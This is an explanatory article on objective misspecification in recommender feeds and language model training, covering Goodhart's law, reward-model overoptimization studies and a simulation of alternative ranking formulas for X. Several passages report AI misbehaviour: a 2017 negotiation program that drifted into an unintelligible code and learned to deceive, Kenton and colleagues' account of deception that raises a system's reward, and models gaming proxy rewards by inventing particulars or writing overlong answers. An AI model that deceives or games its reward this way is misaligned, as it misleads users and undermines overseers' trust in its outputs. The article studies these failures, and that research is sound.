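# Objective misspecification in engagement-ranked feeds and language model training

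## What does it mean for an objective to be misspecified?

Objective misspecification is a mismatch between the quantity that engineers train or tune a machine learning system to raise or lower and what they or its users want from the system. Machine learning systems take their behaviour from data instead of hand-written rules, and two kinds now select or write much of what people read. Recommender systems choose and order the posts, videos and articles in a social media feed, while language models generate text, including the replies of chatbots such as ChatGPT. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, states that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI systems in daily life and that current systems still give false information at times.

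Engagement-ranked feeds and language models usually have targets other than truth. Platforms build feeds to raise engagement, meaning recorded user actions such as clicks, likes, shares, replies and viewing time. Developers train language models to predict text, to please the people who rate their answers, or to score well on tests.

The same mistake occurs in ordinary management. Suppose a company wants its telephone support staff to solve customers' problems, but pays them by the number of calls they close per hour. Solved problems are the *intended goal*, which is what the company wants whether or not anyone measures it. Closed calls are a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. Once pay depends on closed calls, they are also the *objective*, the quantity the staff work to raise. A clerk who hangs up on a difficult caller raises the objective without solving the caller's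 problem. In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr called this "rewarding A, while hoping for B", and *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) applied the phrase to AI.

A misspecified objective need not always conflict with the goal. When staff are rewarded for closing calls, most of the calls they close may well be solved. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) analyses a simplified recommender in which the policy that maximises engagement leaves users much worse off than they could be, while another policy comes close to the best possible result for both engagement and user welfare. Nothing in the engagement objective itself ensures that increasing engagement also benefits users.

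Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate, the share of people shown a video who clicked on it. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, recounts in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* that this made clickbait thumbnails ubiquitous, and that YouTube switched to expected watch time. Under the new proxy, a viewer who clicks and leaves after a minute adds only a minute, so clickbait that disappoints viewers gains little, but a false video that holds people for twenty minutes still scores well. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) gives further reasons why engagement is weak evidence that someone values an item: people reply because they are angry, click because they want more information, and watch addictive videos out of temptation.

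In an early case of misspecification in a language system, Lewis and colleagues trained a program in 2017 to negotiate in dialogue by practicing with copies of itself. According to Kenton and colleagues, the designers rewarded successful negotiation. They also wanted the program to use language people could understand, but the reward included no penalty for failing to do so. The program drifted into a code that was effective in negotiations with its earlier versions but that humans could not understand. It also learned to deceive during this practice, although nobody had designed it to.

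### How a feed ranks posts

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual pipeline. The platform first removes posts that break its rules. A low-compute filter then narrows the remaining pool, which can contain billions of items, to candidates the user might care about. For each candidate, machine learning models predict how likely the user is to take each of several actions, such as clicking, liking or replying. A formula combines these predictions into one ranking score, and the system sorts the candidates by it. A final pass adjusts the order for secondary goals such as variety.

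In the traditional design the formula is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight on that action. In an invented example, post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply, while post B has a 20% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply. If a like counts 1 and a reply counts 10, A scores 0.30 and B scores 0.25, so A ranks first. If a reply also counts 1, A scores 0.12 and B scores 0.205, so B ranks first, even though the posts and the user are the same.

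The models learn the probabilities from records of past behaviour, but people choose which actions count and how much weight each gets. Twitter (now X) published its weights in 2023. In *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan points out that the company stored them apart from the code because staff needed to change them often. Some platforms replace the sum with a neural network that directly predicts the value of showing an item. People then make their choices at an earlier step. Moehring and colleagues explain that the platform first writes rules that assign a value to each past like, post or follow, and the network learns from those values. The company also has higher-level measures of success, which the responsible units within the organisation select or define, according to the primer *Recommender Systems*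 (2023).

The order of posts in a feed matters because people do not read to the end. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, a figure Narayanan cites in the Knight First Amendment Institute guide.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. In its first stage of training, *pretraining*, the model practices predicting the next word in a huge collection of text, given the words so far. Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023), in *Language Models*, explain how the parameters get their values. A loss function, which is the objective here, measures how far the model's prediction is from the actual next word. The training program uses calculus to find the small change to each parameter that would reduce the loss most steeply, makes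 that change, and repeats the cycle.

The loss only compares the model's output with what somebody wrote. Serrano and colleagues give the example of a sentence about the Declaration of Independence that ends "was signed by the Second Continental Congress in the year". Both "1501" and "1776" would be fluent continuations, but only "1776" is true. A good predictor will favour "1776" because most writers put that, so pretraining does teach the model a great deal of correct information, but only to the extent that the text is correct.

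*Post-training* turns this predictor of text into something like an assistant. Developers can write example answers for the system to imitate. They can also ask people to rate or compare answers, train a second model (a *reward model*) to predict those ratings, and then adjust the language model to increase the reward model's output. For some tasks they can use automatic checks, such as whether code passes its tests or whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computing power when the model is run. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes post-training as a push towards outputs that "seem more helpful". The word "seem" is accurate because raters can reward only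 what they notice.

Developers choose a language model's objective at more than one point. They pick the text and the loss for pretraining, and later they write the examples, the instructions to raters and the automatic checks.

### Why accuracy is usually missing

Developers could account for accuracy at any of these steps. Moehring and colleagues list news credibility scores among the possible inputs to a ranking formula, and checking an output against a known answer tests its accuracy. But developers have a smaller supply of such judgements than of clicks and text.

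In the Knight First Amendment Institute guide, Narayanan argues that engagement is useful to a feed's algorithm because it gives feedback on every post. A platform may care about revenue, returning users or even civic goals, but these don't help the algorithm decide what to show one person at one moment, because no good method connects so small a decision to its long-term effect. Text has a similar advantage for training language models, which need "only text", as Serrano and colleagues put it. Each word already comes with the words before it, so nobody has to label anything. They contrast this with a system that answers questions about medical journal articles, where the people who prepare the data must understand the articles, and experts cost more. Labelling billions of posts or sentences for truth would take that kind of labour on a scale nobody has paid for, and the experts would disagree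 on some of them.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) has a category for cases where the designer knows the correct objective, or at least has a way to check it, but checking it often is impractical. Its example is an office-cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers and put aside stray phones. The robot could ask people whether they had lost anything, but not about every object on the floor. Accuracy fits this category fairly well.

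Cost is probably only part of the explanation for feeds, though. Platforms funded by advertising earn more when people stay longer, and Moehring and colleagues observe that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage. Such a team has little reason to buy truth labels even where they are cheap.

### Wrong objective, poor learning, bad data

A feed can show a false post, or a model can give a wrong answer, even when its objective is right. Amodei and colleagues consider an objective wrong if maximising it leads to harmful results "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". A feed that ranks by clicks has a wrong objective by this test, because clickbait would rise further up the feed if the platform could predict every click perfectly.

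A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correctly specified objective, which is a different problem from misspecification. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a video game agent that received a reward if and only if it collected a coin. During training, the coin was usually at the end of the level. When researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the end anyway. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use the title term for such failures, in which a program competently pursues an unintended goal that happened to give good results in training. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) gives the example of a chatbot that schedules meetings. Before Covid-19, its user met people only at restaurants, so the chatbot learned to book restaurants rather than the places the user prefers. The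 chatbot is still good at scheduling, so its failure is not ordinary incompetence.

Bad data is a third possible cause. Kenton and colleagues note that the web text used for pretraining contains factual errors. Pretraining treats the next word on the page as the right answer, so a false sentence trains the model toward a wrong one. The developers of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, filtered their web text with a classifier that scored how closely each text resembled a curated collection. That resemblance is itself a proxy for quality, and Kenton and colleagues expected the filtered data to remain flawed. They also expected model-written text to enter later training sets, where it could make models more confident in their own earlier output.

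Researchers disagree about whether bad data counts as objective misspecification. Amodei and colleagues class it as a problem that can arise even when the objective is correct. Kenton and colleagues, all then at DeepMind, define misspecification as the gap between what the designer intended and what the designer implemented, and they include the data, the training process and the system's behaviour in unfamiliar situations. In one of their examples of a flawed training process, a question-answering system's answers can change the world, so training may favour self-fulfilling prophecies, which are scored as correct because the system made them come true.

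Objective misspecification is narrower than this, and the narrower term is worth keeping because the remedies differ. Cleaner text helps with bad data, and more varied training situations help with goal misgeneralization, but neither helps much when the reward itself favours the wrong thing. The distinction is less clear in pretraining, where the text is both the data and the standard of success. A perfect predictor of web text would reproduce the web's errors about as often as they appear there, and this could equally be called bad data or a wrong objective. Diagnosing the problem from outside is even harder. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) warns that a flawed reward and a misgeneralized goal can produce similar failures, and a system may have both.

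Kenton and colleagues applied these ideas to systems that only produce text. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues had written that systems which simply output a recommendation to people have relatively limited potential for harm. Kenton and colleagues disputed this and drew a distinction useful for studying accuracy. They counted an untrue statement as deception if it leads a person to respond in a way that benefits the system, for example by raising its reward, and as an error if it brings the system no benefit. Under this definition, a system can deceive without having anything like an intention. Developers can act on the distinction because they control the reward. Kenton and colleagues conceded that the evidence was thin in 2021. Most known cases of systems gaming their objectives came from agents that act in physical or simulated environments, and they could cite only a couple from language.

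### Three ways of measuring accuracy

Researchers need a measure of accuracy to find out whether any of this makes feeds or chatbots less accurate, and the available measures work at different levels.

Studies of feeds often grade a post by its source. Independent raters judge how well each publisher reports facts, and every post that links to a publisher gets that publisher's grade. NewsGuard's reliability ratings, which Moehring and colleagues mention, work this way. One rating covers thousands of links, so the method scales to a whole platform, but it mislabels individual posts. It counts a correct weather report from a low-credibility source as misinformation and an inaccurate story from a respected newspaper as sound. Posts that don't link to a rated publisher, including screenshots, personal claims and much video, get no grade.

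Grading by *claim* avoids this because a fact-checker or trained annotator judges the statement itself. But checking is slow, and fact-checkers tend to choose claims that are already spreading or in dispute, so the checked claims are not a random sample and can't be used to estimate what share of a feed is false. Judging statements one at a time can also miss a post that misleads by how it arranges true statements.

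Researchers commonly measure a language model's accuracy rate by giving it a fixed set of questions and calculating the share of its replies that match known answers. Kenton and colleagues single out question answering as a limited domain in which this comparison can detect falsehoods. The method is easy to run and repeat, but it covers only questions with settled and usually short answers, while a chatbot's reply to a real user may contain dozens of claims that no answer key covers. The test questions must also be new to the model, which Serrano and colleagues call the cardinal rule of experiments in their field, because a model trained on the questions may only be repeating the answers. An accuracy rate also counts "I don't know" as a failure, so a model that admits ignorance gets the same mark as one that invents an answer.

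## Why does optimising a proxy harder come to cost the real goal?

Engineers usually choose a proxy because it tracked the goal in past data. For example, people may have watched good videos for longer, or raters may have preferred correct answers. But those patterns formed before any system was optimised for the proxy, and optimisation can break them. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *Goodhart's law* is now better known in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

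Goodhart's law doesn't explain why this happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms, which often occur together. The examples below are invented, and all are about accuracy.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Regressional Goodhart* occurs because a high proxy score comes partly from a high goal value and partly from error. Suppose a developer tests fifty versions of a language model on the same 200 questions and releases the top scorer. The winner is probably better than most of the others, but it probably also got lucky with the questions, so its accuracy will drop on new ones. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest variant to beat, because a statistician can estimate how much of the score is error and discount it. These views are compatible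 because the developer can predict the drop but still can't tell which versions were lucky.

In *extremal Goodhart*, optimisation pushes the system into a range where nobody has observed how the proxy relates to the goal. Suppose that, among ordinary answers, those with more names, dates and figures are more often right, because people who know a subject give particulars. A reward model trained on such answers learns to score particulars highly. A language model trained against it then gives more particulars than its knowledge supports, inventing some of them. The reward model may have learned too simple a rule, such as a straight line where the true relation bends, or the relation may be different at the extreme, and neither problem shows up in typical answers.

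*Causal Goodhart* occurs when someone optimises a proxy that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. Careful authors check their facts and also add footnotes, so text with footnotes tends to be more accurate. If a developer trains a model to add footnotes, the model will add them without doing the fact-checking that made them a sign of accuracy.

*Adversarial Goodhart* requires another party with a different goal. Suppose a platform grades publishers for accuracy on a sample of their articles and ranks their posts by that grade. A publisher could fill its site with correct weather reports and sports results, earn a high grade, and use the extra reach to spread a few false political stories. Manheim and Garrabrant link this variant to Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it.

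A longer test reduces the developer's regressional error, but a larger sample of articles does little to counter a publisher that knows how the platform grades them.

### How much of the goal survives selection?

A small calculation shows when selecting on a proxy is merely wasteful and when it does harm. Give each post a goal value, which is its accuracy relative to the average post, and a proxy value, which is its predicted engagement:

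proxy = goal + error

The error is everything other than the goal that affects engagement, such as surprise, humour or outrage. Suppose the goal and the error both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero, and that the goal has a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 3.

If goal and error are independent, a formula in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gives the expected goal value of a post with a known proxy value:

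expected goal = proxy × 1 / (1 + 3) = proxy / 4

A post that scores 4 on the proxy is therefore, on average, 1 point above the mean in accuracy, and the other 3 points are error. A post that scores 8 is on average 2 points above the mean. Harder selection still makes the feed more accurate, although on average three quarters of the gain in proxy score is error.

That changes if the things that make posts engaging also tend to make them false. Let ρ be the correlation between goal and error. The share of each unit of proxy that arrives as goal is then the covariance of goal and proxy divided by the variance of the proxy:

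share = (1 + 1.73ρ) / (4 + 3.46ρ)

| Correlation between goal and error (ρ) | Goal gained per unit of proxy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 |
| −0.30 | 0.16 |
| −0.58 | 0 |
| −0.80 | −0.31 |

When the correlation between accuracy and the proxy's error is below about −0.58, posts with higher proxy scores are less accurate on average, so selecting harder lowers accuracy. A mild tendency for engaging posts to be false isn't enough here. But the threshold depends on how noisy the proxy is. It equals minus the standard deviation of the goal divided by that of the error, so if the error's variance were 15 instead of 3, a correlation of −0.26 would be enough. When accuracy contributes less to engagement, a weaker link between falsehood and appeal is enough to have this effect.

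In this model, selection either helps at every level or harms at every level, so a proxy can't help at first and harm later. That reversal happens only if something changes as optimisation proceeds, as it does in extremal Goodhart.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome also depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how often very large gaps occur. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful. Long tails make harm more likely. For example, a post that goes viral for reasons unrelated to its truth has a very large gap, and a ranking that picks only the top few posts will include it.

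### Leaving out something people value

Optimisation can also turn from helpful to harmful without any noise. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the world as a list of attributes that a person values. More of each attribute is better, but they share a limited resource, so eventually one can grow only if another shrinks. The system's objective includes only some of the attributes.

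Their illustration is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. The objective covers only revenue and engagement quality. The arithmetic below uses starting values invented for this example.

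| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective rises throughout, while total value rises to a peak and then falls below where it started. Early on, the feed loses a little diversity and well-being but gains a lot in things it had neglected. Later, it loses a lot of diversity and well-being for a small gain in those things. Replacing "diversity" with "accuracy" would leave the numbers unchanged.

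Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, total value eventually falls below any given level, whichever attributes the objective includes and however the optimiser works. First, for every level of value, the possible states that are at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns on every attribute, together with some technical assumptions, ensure this. Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to cause such a loss. In the table, attributes cannot fall below zero, which limits the loss.

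Slots in a feed are a limited resource, since a slot that goes to one post can't go to another. But some posts are both accurate and engaging, so the feed has to choose between accuracy and engagement only when it runs short of them. A language model's limited resource is harder to identify. Many questions have an answer that is both correct and pleasing. Correctness and pleasing people conflict mainly when the truth is unwelcome, or when the model lacks the answer and a confident guess would please people more than "I don't know".

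The theorem also assumes that the optimiser can lower an omitted attribute without hurting its own score. If readers abandon a feed that misleads them, an objective that counts returning readers partly rewards accuracy. This protects accuracy only as far as readers can notice errors, which they often can't.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model fits real systems least well in its assumption that a fixed objective is pursued forever. Companies adjust their ranking weights and stop their training runs. Revision can help in the model, where each step raises total value if people keep updating the objective to cover the attributes where a small change currently matters most, and the optimiser moves in small steps and wastes nothing. Another remedy is to hold the omitted attributes constant while the system works. Both remedies require somebody to know the state of the omitted attributes. YouTube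 could see clickbait in its own data when it moved from clicks to watch time, but few platforms have a comparable measure of whether content is true.

The paper is theoretical and contains no measurements from a real feed or language model. Its prediction of unlimited loss can't literally hold for accuracy, because a feed can't be more than 100% false. The prediction worth testing is that results on the real goal first improve and then get worse, and researchers have tested this on reward models.

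### The turning point in reward models

In 2022 Gao and colleagues at OpenAI studied how true quality changes as a language model is optimised against a reward model. Human ratings were too expensive to collect at every step, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

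They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, so a larger n means harder optimisation. In *reinforcement learning*, a training program adjusts the language model itself to raise the proxy score. To track how far each method had gone, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence, a measure of how much the output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. Writing d for its square root, they found that these formulas fitted the gold score R:

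best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial gain, and β how quickly the gain wears off. The gold score starts at zero, rises and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. Setting the slope of the gold score to zero gives its peak, at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5 with a gold score of 1.25, and the score is back to zero at d = 5. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then tested its predictions for n up to 60,000.

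Larger reward models had a smaller β. Training on more comparisons generally gave better gold scores, though with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models did barely better than chance. Adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. A stronger language model was expected to exploit the proxy sooner, but in the only two sizes compared, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

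Gao and colleagues connect these curves to the four variants. Regressional error alone can't make the gold score fall, as the quarter-share calculation shows, so they attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the language model starts to produce answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. In other experiments, they had seen optimised models write very long answers when short ones would have been better. They did not expect their models to be capable of adversarial strategies, and warned that the formulas might fail for models that are.

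These experiments are now dated in scale, since all the models belonged to the GPT-3 family. They also bear only indirectly on accuracy. The gold score comes from another reward model, so the curves measure how far a proxy departs from simulated approval and don't include any further gap between what raters approve and what is true. Gao and colleagues name a gap of this kind, between labels and actual human intent, as the main limitation of their work.

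Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and newer proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their theoretical model, the most that optimisation can gain is proportional to

√min(K, log(pM))

up to constants, where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. When K is small, the gain grows with √K, which agrees with the early part of the 2022 curves. Once K exceeds the logarithm of the data, further optimisation has nothing left to learn from and risks over-optimising. The safe amount of optimisation therefore grows with the data, but extremely slowly.

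Their experiments varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score each proxy could reach. This peak closely followed √log M, which explained between 95% and 99% of the variation, even when random noise reversed a third of the labels. Over that 500-fold increase in comparisons, √log M rose only from about 2.5 to 3.6. The exact formula remains uncertain, because plain log M fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy, and slightly better with noisy labels. But the results do rule out a peak that grows in proportion to M or √M.

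The 2026 work confirms the early rise and adds a clean rule for data, which Gao and colleagues had looked for but not found. Its setup still differs from deployed systems, because the preferences came from a reward model and the researchers selected or reweighted answers a language model had already written instead of training the model. Aouad and colleagues also review findings that methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model, show the same rise and fall, and that combining several reward models or scoring uncertain answers pessimistically reduces the damage. Limiting how hard a system optimises is an older idea, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reviews several proposals for it.

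### When optimisation changes the data

In these experiments the gold model stays the same however hard the system optimises. A deployed feed has no such fixed reference, because what it shows people affects their habits, producers adapt to what ranks well, and the resulting clicks become training data for the next version.

Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, makes this loop central to a broader account. She uses *functional misalignment* to mean a systematic mismatch between algorithms' skill at predicting observable behaviour and the human goals those predictions are supposed to serve. She proposes three mechanisms. Quick, emotional reactions are more frequent and more predictable than considered judgements, so a system that learns from behaviour learns mostly from reactions. The loop from behaviour to data to ranking and back then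 magnifies small early differences. Across millions of users, this produces collective effects that nobody chose, such as polarisation. Her account implies that better prediction may make matters worse, as it would in a feed that ranks by clicks.

Lerman's paper is a position paper with no test of its own, and some of its claims have better evidence than others. The loop has experimental support. In the 2006 MusicLab study, as she reports it, participants rated songs by unknown artists that the site ranked by past downloads. A few songs dominated, a song's popularity varied widely between identical set-ups, and its quality, measured separately, predicted its popularity poorly. The experiment shows that a ranking by popularity can fail to reflect quality even without personalisation, but it studied taste in music, not factual accuracy.

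Lerman argues that engagement diverges from what users want because reactions are easier to predict. She cites 2025 work in which Milli and colleagues found that optimising for engagement amplified divisive content and reduced user satisfaction. This supports the existence of a gap but doesn't establish her explanation for it. The collective effects are the least settled. Lerman acknowledges that researchers still debate whether social media harms mental health, and she argues, but has not shown, that misinformation is more a symptom of hostility between groups than a cause of it. She also notes that researchers have typically studied these elements in isolation, so the idea that they form a single process remains a hypothesis.

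New feedback can also repair a proxy. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of pausing training k times to collect new human comparisons and train a new reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, the final gold score in reinforcement learning rises by βd log k, because each new reward model is trained on the kind of answers the language model now writes. They did not test this calculation, and retraining would not reduce the regressional error. The repair also depends on the new labels measuring the goal itself. New clicks only improve a feed's predictions of what people click, and new ratings from people who can't spot a false answer only improve a reward model's predictions of what such people like.

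## How can ranking by engagement favour less accurate posts?

Outsiders can use X's published ranking weights to work out what kind of post its formula favours. Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, called their release in 2023 the first time a major platform had disclosed how it calculates engagement. A predicted reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. Other terms included a heavy penalty for predicted negative feedback, such as a click on "not interested". The formula appeared to ignore passive signals such as pausing over a post.

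X released the code of a newer system in January 2026 and its weights in August. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that X kept the weighted sum but cut the reply weight to 5.0. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guide whose writer used AI to read the code, counts about sixty predicted actions. A like still has a weight of 0.5, copying the link has 20, and reporting the post has −234. Viewing time now adds 0.004 per predicted second. The reply weight rises to 20 for original posts when the viewer and the author follow each other.

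None of X's predictions is about whether a post is true, so ranking by engagement can favour less accurate posts only if people react to them differently than to accurate ones. Researchers disagree about why they would.

### Quick reactions in place of replies

Li and Gao blame the way the formula adds reactions together. Consider two hypothetical posts, with the probability that one viewer will take each action:

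| | Reply | Repost | Like | Score, 2023 weights | Score, reply weight 5.0 | Multiplicative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.315 | 0.230 | 0.159 |
| Post B | 0.015 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.2525 | 0.125 | 0.213 |

Post B is one and a half times as likely as post A to draw a reply, but post A ranks first under the 2023 weights. A scores 0.0675 points lower than B on replies but 0.13 points higher on reposts and likes. Reducing the reply weight to 5.0 while keeping the other two weights unchanged increases A's lead from 25% to 84%.

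Li and Gao call this property *engagement fungibility*. Under the 2023 weights, a given probability of a like is always worth 1/27 of the same probability of a reply, even for a post that almost nobody will reply to. They prove that any formula with fixed exchange rates of this kind ranks posts in the same order as some weighted sum. To remove the property, a platform has to change the form of the formula. One alternative that they tested is multiplicative:

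score = S_slow × (1 + α × S_fast)

S_slow is the weighted sum for replies and quotes (reposts with a comment added), S_fast is the weighted sum for likes and plain reposts, and α sets how much S_fast can raise a post's score. With α at 1, post A scores 0.135 × 1.18 = 0.159 and post B scores 0.2025 × 1.05 = 0.213, so B ranks first. A post with no predicted replies or quotes would score zero, however many likes it was predicted to get.

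B need not be more accurate than A in this example. Li and Gao connect the formula to misinformation by arguing that replies take thought while likes and reposts take one click, and that posts from unreliable sources depend more on likes and reposts. They have direct evidence for the difference in reactions. Among posts on X with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of the replies, reposts and quotes on an average low-credibility post, compared with 46.4% on a high-credibility one.

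Their evidence that replies reflect thought is weaker. Longer posts and posts by more prominent authors drew a larger share of replies, which fits the idea but doesn't establish it. People also reply because they are angry, as Milli and colleagues pointed out in 2020.

### Testing other formulas on election posts

Li and Gao built a simulation to find out what a different formula would do, using a public collection of 40.3 million posts about the 2024 US election. The posts date from May to November 2024, when X was still using the 2023 algorithm. The researchers labelled a post as low-credibility if it linked to sites on Iffy+, which combines several lists of unreliable publishers, and as high-credibility if it linked to mainstream outlets on a hand-compiled list. Only 2.2% of the posts got either label.

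X had not released its trained ranking model, so Li and Gao trained a smaller one. It uses 18 features of the author, the post and the time of day to predict replies, reposts, likes and quotes. Their simulator converts each post's score into a number of views, then draws reactions at random around the predicted rates. Li and Gao tuned the simulator under the 2023 weights until its reply counts resembled the real ones, then changed only the scoring formula. They ran 2,500 low-credibility and 2,500 high-credibility posts through each formula 100 times.

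The "credibility gap" is the average exposure of low-credibility posts minus that of high-credibility posts, and a formula "narrows" it by lowering this number. The number was already negative on X, where low-credibility posts in the collection received only about a third of the average impressions of high-credibility ones (an impression is one display of a post to a user). The simulator gave a similar ratio. Narrowing the gap therefore extends a lead that reliable sources already have. Any advantage the weighted sum gives unreliable sources is relative to the exposure they would get under another formula.

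In a simulation that gave a post with a median score about 100 views, the multiplicative rule lowered the gap by 16 views per post. A *threshold gate*, which multiplies the ordinary score by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on predicted replies and quotes, lowered the gap by 38 views. Halving the reply weight while keeping the sum raised the gap by 1.5 views.

Li and Gao then tried 2,083 ways of dividing the weights among the four reactions. Of these, 74.3% widened the gap, and only 1.0% narrowed it by at least half as much as the gate did. The best put all the weight on quotes and achieved 74.6% of the gate's reduction, but it would have made the feed very different. Among settings that kept the order of posts close to the original, the best achieved 24.3% of that reduction. The weights that X adopted in 2026 had no statistically significant effect on the gap.

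Two of Li and Gao's results suggest that quick reactions standing in for replies explain less than half of the 38 views by which the gate lowered the gap. Setting the weights on likes and reposts to zero prevents quick reactions from substituting for replies, but it achieved only 6.9% of the gate's reduction. Li and Gao also built a placebo gate that required predicted likes and reposts instead of replies and quotes. It lowered the gap by 12 views less than the real gate did, which implies about two thirds of the reduction. High-credibility posts have more predicted engagement overall, so a steep threshold on almost any kind of engagement may help them. The mix of reactions still matters, because the placebo promoted posts that depend on quick reactions, while the real gate demoted them.

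### What the threshold gate gains and costs

The gate's formula is

score = weighted sum × σ((S_slow − θ) / scale)

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. When S_slow equals the threshold θ, the gate halves the score. The scale sets how abruptly it opens. For the two posts above, a threshold of 0.17 and a scale of 0.035 would multiply A's score by 0.27 and B's by 0.72, which gives 0.085 and 0.181 and puts B first.

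A steep gate lowers most posts' scores and gives the remaining posts a very large number of views, so the gap in views per post can exaggerate the gate's effect. Li and Gao therefore also measured shares of a fixed total exposure. The low-credibility share fell by 5.0% at a threshold of 1 and by 8.1% at a threshold of 2, while the high-credibility share rose by 3.9% and 6.4%. These are relative changes, and they are consistent with each other only if low-credibility posts started with about 44% of the exposure. The threshold of 2 would then leave them with a little over 40%.

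In the simulation, the gate raised expected engagement per view by about 17% at a threshold of 1, because it moves views towards posts with high predicted engagement. The top tenth of posts stayed the same. This is reassuring for a platform, but it limits the benefit, because people see the top of a feed most and the gate mainly reorders the middle.

The gate lowered the position of 52.8% of low-credibility posts, but also 38.6% of high-credibility ones, so a reliable report that people like without discussing can move down the ranking. Unlabelled posts, about 97% of the collection, moved up slightly on average.

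In the most important test for accuracy, Li and Gao had a language model rate the claims in 400 posts as misleading, unclear or not misleading, without showing it how credible the posts' sources were. The gate demoted the misleading posts slightly less than the others. Li and Gao repeated the check on 851 posts that had received Community Notes, in which X's users add corrections or context; 805 of those notes rated the post misleading. The posts with notes also depended less on quick reactions than similar posts without them, possibly because people reply to misleading posts to dispute them and the gate counts those replies in the posts' favour.

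Li and Gao therefore don't present the gate as a misinformation detector, but they did combine it with a text classifier trained on the 400 rated posts. With a small weight on the classifier, the combined score demoted misleading posts significantly more than others and kept 97% of the original demotion for the posts that depended most on quick reactions. This result is a proof of concept on very little data. The combined score works by giving the ranker information about the claims themselves.

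The simulation also leaves out much of what would happen on a live platform. Its users never change their habits, and its ranker never retrains on the reactions that the new formula produces. The ranker uses no information about the viewer, so it gives a post the same score for everyone, and it omits the negative feedback that X's real formula penalises. Li and Gao argue that replies are harder to fake in bulk than likes, but this argument is weaker now that language models can write replies at almost no cost.

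### Impulse and outrage

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) discuss the difference between quick reactions and considered wishes more generally in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare a feed to a bowl of crisps at a party. A host who sees an empty bowl and refills it may make things worse for guests who wish they had stopped eating.

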